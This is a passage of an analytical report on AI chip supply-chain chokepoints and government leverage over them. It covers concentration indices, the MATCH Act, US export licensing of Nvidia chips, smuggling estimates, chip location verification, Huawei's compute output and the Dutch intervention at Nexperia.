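| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | Follows from there being one seller |
| Most advanced processor manufacturing | Taiwan, 92% | n.a. | Policy research report |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 | Market-research estimate |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Market-research estimate |
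| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | Official American statistics |

The three memory suppliers hold the entire market. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of exactly 4,174, about as concentrated as a market with 2.4 equal-sized firms.

These figures vary in reliability. Akimitsu sorts the data into four grades: "measured" values come from official statistics or primary counts, "derived" values are calculated from measured ones, "modelled" values are documented estimates, and "proxy" values substitute for something nobody has counted directly. Gallium is the best-documented market in the table, because the United States Geological Survey publishes each country's production. The clearest proxies in the study are in cloud computing and the use of AI models rather than chipmaking. The chip figures come mostly from market-research firms and can change from one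 quarter to the next.

The packaging score depends heavily on the estimate that TSMC has 90 per cent of the market. Akimitsu squares that share to get 8,100 and leaves the small remainder out of the sum. If TSMC's true share were 80 per cent, the same method would give 6,400. The market would still be very concentrated, so the error would matter little for the argument here.

Taiwan's 92 per cent share deserves more caution. Akimitsu dates the chip figures to 2025, but the source for this one is a 2021 report. TSMC has since started making advanced processors in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now. Like the gallium figure, it is also a country's share rather than a firm's. The two kinds of share measure different things, because a country may have many producers and still be able to stop all of them from exporting.

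### Why losing an input matters more than its price

A firm with no competitors can raise its price, and competition authorities usually worry about that. Akimitsu uses a standard formula to show when a price rise matters. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, pᵢ the price of an input and xᵢ the quantity of it that each unit needs. The input's share of the cost is then:

θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C

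This share is also the percentage by which the product's cost rises when the input's price rises by 1 per cent:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln pᵢ = θᵢ

Suppose a device costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 worth of a rare metal, so θ is 0.001. If the metal becomes ten times as expensive and the manufacturer uses the same quantity, the device costs $1,009. If the manufacturer can adjust the recipe, the formula still holds for small price changes, because a firm that has already chosen the cheapest mix of inputs saves almost nothing by changing it slightly. For large increases, substitution can only reduce the added cost.

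The formula assumes that the manufacturer can still buy the metal. If it can't, it loses $1,000 of production because it lacks $1 of metal. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters that fits this account. When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers also lost heavily, and they lost most when the supplier made something specific to them that was hard to replace.

Nvidia has real power through the price of its finished AI chips, unlike suppliers of the metals in them. Akimitsu cites an estimate that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At that share, a 10 per cent rise in server prices would raise the total cost by about 6 per cent, which a developer would certainly notice. The power of a company that supplies a cheap metal, chemical or spare part comes almost entirely from its ability to withhold the product.

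A state could benefit from this because it can make a supplier withhold something without owning it, as long as the supplier obeys the state's laws. A German firm could often turn to another bank, but a chip fabricator that ASML refuses cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else.

### No single government holds the whole chain

No government has the authority to take over every narrow point in this chain, because these include TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, the memory makers in South Korea, and the designers and software firms in the United States. The Dutch government could give orders to ASML, and it has intervened at another chip firm, Nexperia, but it cannot give orders to TSMC.

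Because the chip supply chain is so long, several governments could stop production but none could direct it. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines and spare parts, every advanced chip plant outside the country would eventually suffer. To direct production, a government would need the designer, the fabricator, the memory makers and the equipment suppliers to keep working together, and it could command only those on its own territory.

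Governments could get round this by acting together. Belfield proposes an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. This would put the narrow points in the supply chain under one policy, though each government would have to keep consenting to it.

The United States has relied more on extending its own law abroad. Akimitsu places this in a literature that begins with Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large country could draw smaller ones into trade with it and then exploit their dependence. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to modern networks in their article *Weaponized Interdependence*. As Akimitsu summarises it, a state with legal authority over the hub of a global network can cut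 off its adversaries (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

Hilferding's state gets its power by taking over the firms at the centre, but in Farrell and Newman's account the state needs only jurisdiction over those firms, which can remain private. Their account also covers the information a state can gather this way, which may matter as much as its ability to deny access. A government that requires a licence for each sale of chipmaking equipment learns who is trying to buy it, even if it approves every application.

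### The foreign direct product rule

Most of the American government's reach over foreign chipmakers comes from the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls beyond goods leaving the country to goods made elsewhere with American technology. If TSMC uses certain American software or equipment to make a chip in Taiwan, American law can require a licence before TSMC sells it to a particular buyer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

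The definition in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill discussed below, lists the main ways a foreign product can be connected to American technology. The product can be the direct product of American software or technology, or it can come from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. The second connection matters more for chips, because advanced plants everywhere use some American machines.

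The United States applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying it. TSMC had more to lose from a break with its American suppliers and customers than from losing Huawei's business, so the US government did not need to own any of TSMC or put troops in its factory.

This is a form of command, but it depends on conditions that American law cannot guarantee. A foreign firm obeys because it needs American parts, software or buyers, or because it fears penalties. It would have less reason to obey if it could remove the American parts from its products at a reasonable cost, and each new use of the rule gives foreign firms and their governments another reason to try. There is little sign that they can remove those parts quickly at the leading edge, where even the Dutch and Japanese machines contain American components.

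The United States has also worked through allied governments. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the export licence. This arrangement is more secure than a rule imposed from Washington because the Dutch state enforces it in its own courts. But the Dutch government can decide how strict its export controls are, and American legislators think they are not strict enough.

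### The MATCH Act

Chinese plants can still buy many DUV machines, and engineers can use these to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. American rules restrict American toolmakers more tightly than Dutch and Japanese rules restrict theirs, a difference that supporters of the MATCH Act call the "allied gap". A Chinese plant that cannot buy an American machine may therefore be able to buy a Dutch or Japanese one, in which case the American firm loses a sale and the plant still gets a machine. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281* that the Act would close the gap by giving allies a deadline.

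Under the Senate bill, the Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese plants to be covered. American diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not done so within 150 days, and diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would extend American jurisdiction to that country's equipment. It could control the machines directly or restrict the use of the essential American components in them. It would also require licences to service machines at the listed plants, and would refuse to grant them.

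The Act would extend existing export rules in two ways. The rules normally disregard American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but the Act would count any American content. It would also cover foreign products containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, so this could bring almost any chipmaking equipment under American law.

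A House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), was milder on timing. It gave allies 240 days and had the Act expire after five years. It also listed removing allied countries' existing exemptions under American export rules as one way to apply pressure. By granting those exemptions, the United States had chosen not to use some of the reach it already claimed.

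The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion along with two bills on finished AI chips. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had kept the 150-day deadline but dropped the outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China, requiring it to get American permission instead. As of 5 December Congress had not held its final vote, which legislators expected before the year-end recess.

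The Dutch government strongly opposes the Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went too far, partly because they would cover technology that cannot make AI chips. He promised to resist the Act even after adoption (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026). He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

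ASML makes about 20 per cent of its sales in China. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. It also quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who objected that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

The Dutch objection is partly about money, but its point about scope is reasonable. A rule that covers machines for ordinary chips does more than limit frontier AI. It may still be the only practical way to stop a plant from improving its methods on older machines, and the bill's supporters want to hold back the Chinese chip industry in general. A government that only wanted to make AI safer would find much of the Act unnecessary.

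The Act also shows that American jurisdiction falls short of Hilferding's condition. It would give foreign suppliers 150 days while the United States negotiated with their home governments, whereas a government in Berlin could have acted on six Berlin banks without negotiating with another government. If the Act passes, the United States may well be able to stop ASML from selling or repairing machines in China, but it still could not make ASML build more machines or send them to a buyer it chose.

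### China's hold on gallium

China, like the United States, has supplies it can withhold. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that alumina refineries can recover as a by-product of making aluminium. AI processors consist mainly of silicon, but manufacturers use gallium in radio, optical and power chips, some of which data centres need.

China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply, as Akimitsu reports. China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and extended the suspension in November 2026, but only until 27 January 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the ban on exports to American military users remains in force. A Chinese researcher quoted in the newspaper, which belongs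 to the Communist Party, called the extension a sign of goodwill, but two months also leaves American buyers very little time to plan.

China did not have to seize any gallium producers to restrict exports, and it did not need to have only a few of them, because customs officers can hold back the output of fifty refineries as well as one. Border controls can therefore replace Hilferding's first condition when a government wants to deny something to foreigners. They would not help it control how its own firms used the metal.

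Gallium also shows how a supplier can lose leverage. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan once produced the metal but stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Companies in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States have announced recovery projects since the 2023 controls. The projects need only extra equipment at existing plants, not new mines, but they will have to survive if Chinese producers cut prices again.

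An EUV machine would take far longer to replace than a supply of gallium, but being cut off from either gives a country the same incentive to replace it, and China has been spending heavily on its own chipmaking equipment. A government that relies on cutting off supplies has to consider whether it will still have that advantage the next time it wants to use it.

### Could a government run a plant it had seized?

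None of these measures requires a government to operate anything, but seizure does. No government has yet seized an advanced chip plant, so whether one could run it has to be judged from what the plant depends on.

A government that took control of TSMC's most advanced factories in Taiwan would have the buildings, the machines and some stocks of chemicals and parts. It would also have the masks, the patterned plates that carry customers' existing designs, so it might be able to keep making the chips already in production. To make new chips, it would need designs from Nvidia, Apple and other customers abroad, who could refuse to send them. Even the existing AI processors would be useless without high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

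The staff matter just as much. A plant is profitable only if a high proportion of the chips on each wafer work, and engineers achieve this by constantly making small adjustments to hundreds of steps. Much of what they know comes from experience with particular machines. A new owner who left their pay and managers unchanged might keep most of them. An invading army probably couldn't, and engineers who stayed under threat could do great damage by working badly.

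The equipment needs regular attention from its makers, and the MATCH Act offers some evidence of this. The House version suggests that officials consider controls on electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat during processing, as well as light sources, optics and lasers. Both versions would restrict servicing. These provisions make sense only if Chinese plants still need foreign parts and engineers for machines they already own. They are evidence of what legislators expect, but they do not prove that a plant would stop within any particular time. A plant with large stocks of parts and skilled mechanics might run for months, especially on older equipment. But a government that seized TSMC would face the same kind of pressure from ASML and the American and Japanese toolmakers, with a much larger share of its production at stake.

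Chemicals and software add to the problem. Photoresists are hard to make and deteriorate in storage, and Japanese firms supply many of the best ones. The machines run on their makers' software, and designing new chips requires programs from a few firms. A government could copy some of these products, but faults would be harder to correct without the original suppliers.

Running a seized chip fabricator would be harder than running the State Bank was for the Bolsheviks. They had difficulties, but they could replace the striking officials because bookkeeping is a common skill. Few people know how to repair an EUV machine, and many of them work for ASML in the Netherlands. A government that seized a fabricator elsewhere would not control those workers, and they could refuse to service its machines.

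A government can also change a bank's ledger by decree. If it cancels a debt, transfers an account or orders a bank to pay someone, the new entry has legal force. But no decree can make a machine with a misaligned mirror print a working circuit. Banks are more vulnerable than factories in one respect, because depositors who lose confidence can empty them in days. The German government overcame that problem in 1931 with guarantees and public money, but these would not replace a laser missing from a chipmaking machine.

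The outcome would depend heavily on how a government took over. If Taiwan nationalised TSMC peacefully, with its allies' consent, the suppliers would probably keep delivering and the engineers would keep coming to work, much as German bank staff did after 1931. A foreign seizure would be closer to Petrograd, where bank staff went on strike, and suppliers in several countries could also stop deliveries. The seizure could still succeed in denying chips to other countries if the plant were ruined, though the government that seized it would get none either.

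## United States export controls on AI chips

American export controls on finished AI chips are older than the MATCH Act, which concerns the machines that make chips. They are the longest-running attempt by any government to govern AI through a few sellers. The rules cover any chip above a technical threshold, but in practice they mostly affect Nvidia and its much smaller American rival, AMD.

### How a licence requirement works

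The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that may need an export licence. Before shipping a chip, the seller checks whether it is on the list, which country it is going to, who will use it and what for. If a licence is required, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments and can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The foreign direct product rule extends this duty to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Anyone who later resells a chip to another country may also need a licence.

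Whether an application succeeds depends largely on the review policy for that type of sale. Under a "presumption of denial" it will almost certainly fail, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application individually. BIS can move a chip from one policy to the other without changing the list, and the move can be worth billions of dollars to the seller.

BIS can also act without a public rule, by telling a company in writing that a particular product now needs a licence. It sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, several weeks before the first general rule, and another to Nvidia in April 2025. These letters are the part of export law closest to Hilferding's idea of commanding a few named firms.

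### Chips designed to fit the rules

The general rules of October 2022 aimed to keep China from getting the compute for frontier AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that many analysts miss this aim because they treat the controls as semiconductor policy. Training a leading model in 2023 took about 25,000 AI chips, and experts quoted in the paper think it could take millions by 2030. Controls with this aim can succeed without stopping every chip, as long as they limit how many China gets.

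Officials needed a way to say which chips were too powerful. They now use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's figure, but has fast memory that makes it good at running trained models.

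In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a continued ban for China. It also placed export controls on the weights of some models. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the confusion over which parts still applied, since some restated older guidance.

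### The government's share of the sales

An April 2025 letter from the administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned investors that this would cost it about $5.5 billion. The ban lasted three months, until what Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as a quiet reversal, in which officials assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had been necessary to get China to release materials that American industry needed. Lutnick also argued that selling China some chips would keep its developers attached to American technology. In Hilferding's terms, the sales were an attempt to keep the customer dependent by supplying it.

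In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they made for China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia could have challenged the payment in court, but it needed the government's approval for later shipments.

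President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent share. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, limited the volume and required testing in the United States. The testing requirement also solved the legal problem, because chips on their way from Taiwan to China now entered the United States first, and the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

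The sums are small for a government. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the third quarter of 2026 at $2.4 billion, and a quarter of that is $600 million. This money probably did not decide the policy. Lutnick's account of the trade in materials is a more likely explanation, but it raises the same difficulty, which is that officials can use the power to refuse a chip for any purpose. Within a year they used it for national security, for revenue and as leverage in trade talks.

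### What the licence records revealed

Export licences are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish some of the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter.

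The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military, so one department was warning against these companies while another licensed sales to them. The public learned of the approvals only because a committee chairman objected.

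EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", so the total counts approvals rather than deliveries. At $25,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of third-quarter sales would come to fewer than 100,000 chips. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped all shipments to China of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. Part of the gap between approvals and shipments may be due to Chinese officials, who had discouraged companies from buying American chips since 2025, a pressure that Hilferding's plough-maker did not face when buying the state's steel.

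The administration changed direction again that month. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. Morrison Foerster note an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and restricted renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the rule came as Trump was preparing to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

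In nineteen months the administration banned a chip, allowed it for a fee, allowed a much stronger one and then closed some of the routes around its own limits. It did this without an act of Congress or taking over a factory. Officials can act quickly by controlling a few sellers, but they or their successors can undo the result just as quickly. A Chinese developer therefore has good reason to prepare for controls to tighten or loosen.

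### How much compute China has

Nobody outside China knows how much compute the country has. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks on customers' identities, the American government cannot tell how China uses its compute. Published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

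Those figures cover data centres of every kind, and they suggest that China's shortage is not mainly one of buildings or electricity. Its position in AI chips is much weaker. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates production by Huawei, China's leading designer, as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
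| H100-equivalents per chip, 2026 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much calculation, so its total output of computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and the two are level in memory speed per dollar. All these comparisons use the makers' specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes its chips perform worse in practice.

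Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on the buildings and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate the power of the computers inside. They inferred which chips the buildings held from Huawei's sales over time. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

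The estimate has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. The method depends on guesses about what is inside the buildings, but Cottier and Bye looked at other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

The power capacity at Horinger also indicates how inefficient Huawei's chips are. Four buildings with dense cooling have 286 megawatts for computers, and three of them are running. If the buildings have about equal capacity, those three have about 215 megawatts. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s needed 25 megawatts, so 81,000 H100s would need about 100. Huawei's chips therefore seem to use about twice as much power as H100s for the same computation, and Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient than the H100. This is less of a problem for China than for most countries because it has plenty of electricity.

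### Chips that arrive anyway

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for tighter controls, cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024. The estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The middle figure of 140,000 is a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

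Later figures are larger. In March 2026, American prosecutors brought a case over $2.5 billion of hardware. That sum would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips at the prices in the 2024 estimate, or fewer if it also covered the servers around them. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power to run about 1.2 million H100s, based on their power use in Amazon's cluster. This conversion is rough, and the 1.5 gigawatts seems to cover more than one year. But if the estimate is even close to right, China has received more compute in restricted American chips than Huawei will make in 2026.

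The licensing system may also have failed to keep out suspicious intermediaries. Mast's committee alleged that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

Smuggling on this scale means that the controls fail to stop many chips. It also suggests that buyers do depend on the restricted chips, because they would hardly take such risks if Huawei's could replace them. Smuggled chips cost more, and buyers cannot rely on the maker for repairs or on the next shipment arriving. These problems matter more to a developer planning a cluster of 100,000 chips than to one that needs a few hundred.

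### Checking where a chip is

BIS usually loses sight of a chip after it leaves the seller. Location verification is an attempt to change that. In the version its supporters favour, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies to a server within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of it. Congestion can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away and may cause a false alarm, but it cannot make a distant chip seem near. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles, enough to tell Malaysia from China, and reports working prototypes on the H100 that need only new software.

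The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, would make such checks compulsory. It gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported AI chips have some means of proving their location. On-site inspections would also count, as would certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, so a data centre with no internet connection could comply. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had been moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The duties fall on the chip's designer and exporter, and a fabricator such as TSMC is exempt unless it also designs the chip, so the law would again apply mainly to Nvidia.

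Nvidia has objected that its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside a permitted area. The Action Fund replies that the bill forbids both, but the draft says only that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or a location device built into the hardware. It does not ban a company from installing them or prevent a later law from requiring them.

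The Action Fund is also too reassuring about privacy. It says companies would keep location data to themselves unless there was a problem to report. But the draft lets the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply that information. This may well be justified for equipment this powerful, but foreign customers are entitled to know that the American government could ask where their computers are.

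Trade associations add that nobody has tested the technique at a global scale and that tracking would drive buyers to other suppliers. The Action Fund replies that sellers could export more chips if they could prove where the chips are, since the alternative is to restrict whole countries. The November 2026 rule, which required licences for exports to five countries for fear of diversion, supports this argument. The objection about testing is weaker than it sounds, because a global system can be fully tested only by running it.

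But location verification would not recover a missing chip or stop it from working. If a server in Malaysia stops getting quick replies from a chip, BIS learns that the chip may have been moved and can refuse the next shipment to its buyer.

### The bills before Congress

Mast introduced a second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, in December 2025, after Trump allowed the H200 sales. It would treat large chip exports to China and other rivals rather like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before granting a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to object. The bill would also temporarily bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper.

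The notification procedure would make licensing less secret, but it might not stop many sales. Congress would need to pass a joint resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped one this way. A ban written into law would bind officials more firmly, because they could not lift it in exchange for minerals.

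Senator Tim Scott cleared both bills and the MATCH Act for inclusion in the fiscal 2027 defence bill, and they await the same final vote. But Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for passing the defence bill without chip provisions, because he thinks they would harm the American industry.

### A preserved lead or a faster rival

Supporters of the controls point to the compute gap. SMIC, the Chinese fabricator that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects it to remain at roughly half of TSMC's transistor density until 2030. High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's 2025 flagship contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's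 chips in 2026 (510,000 of 1.5 million) rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei's chips substitute for Nvidia's, but much of its output therefore still depends on the same foreign suppliers.

Licensed sales could have closed part of the gap quickly. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have supplied about as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Huawei's production at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, because a hundredfold increase would then be four times Nvidia's current output.

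One argument against the controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed because Chinese customers had moved to local rivals. Huawei's output has since nearly doubled in a year, and the company can sell everything it makes. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Engineers short of chips have also learned to get more from each one. SemiAnalysis's examples include serving many users' requests together and splitting the work of answering them between different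 machines.

There is also evidence against this reading. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad while it cannot meet demand in China, so it is not yet taking Nvidia's customers in other countries.

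The two sides disagree about how fast Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had been free to sell in China, which nobody can observe. The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway, but secure demand surely helped too. The controls seem to have kept China well behind in compute for this decade and have probably improved Huawei's prospects in the next, so both sides can be right about different periods.

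The American lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and that the American advantage would lie in total compute. Chinese models came close but did not quite catch up. Parekh, a technology commentator, estimates in *AI* (2026) that the American lead was three to six months before the restrictions of November 2026, and expects it to grow to nine. He attributes China's position partly to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models. A 25-fold difference in chip production had given American companies a lead of a few months in the best models, though it also lets them serve more users and run more experiments.

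### What the seller keeps after the sale

A German bank that had lent to a steelworks could refuse to renew the loan. Nvidia has much less power over chips it has already sold. It can withhold repairs and new software, and BIS can punish a buyer by refusing the next order, but the buyer can keep using the chips for years. BIS can decide which Chinese company gets a licence and forbid military use as a condition, but it has no reliable way to see what chips in Shenzhen are computing.

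The American government's power to refuse export licences gives it leverage only while buyers need more chips. Frontier developers need more because the largest training runs keep growing. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, a cluster that matches today's largest run will supply only a quarter of what the largest run needs a year from now. Someone who wants to run an existing model can manage with older hardware, and an export licence gives the government no further say over that use.

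## The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch state intervened in the running of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The government took the power to block the company's decisions, and a court suspended the chief executive and removed nearly all of the owner's voting rights. This went further than export licensing, which leaves owners in control of their company.

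Nexperia makes basic parts such as transistors and diodes for cars, phones and household electronics, not AI chips. It produces more than 110 billion parts a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2026). The case matters here because states rarely take even partial control of a chip firm, and the consequences of this intervention have been visible for more than a year.

### A Dutch head office with plants abroad

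Nexperia grew out of Philips's semiconductor division. Wingtech, a Shenzhen electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, became Nexperia's chief executive.

The Dutch state had direct authority over Nexperia's head office but very little of its machinery. The company makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the head of Nexperia's Chinese business says about 70 per cent of shipments used to come from a single plant at Dongguan, in southern China. That would be more than 75 billion chips a year.

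### American warnings and Dutch fears

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods and technology. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed in charge, according to court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). In late September, just before the Dutch order, the United States extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia.

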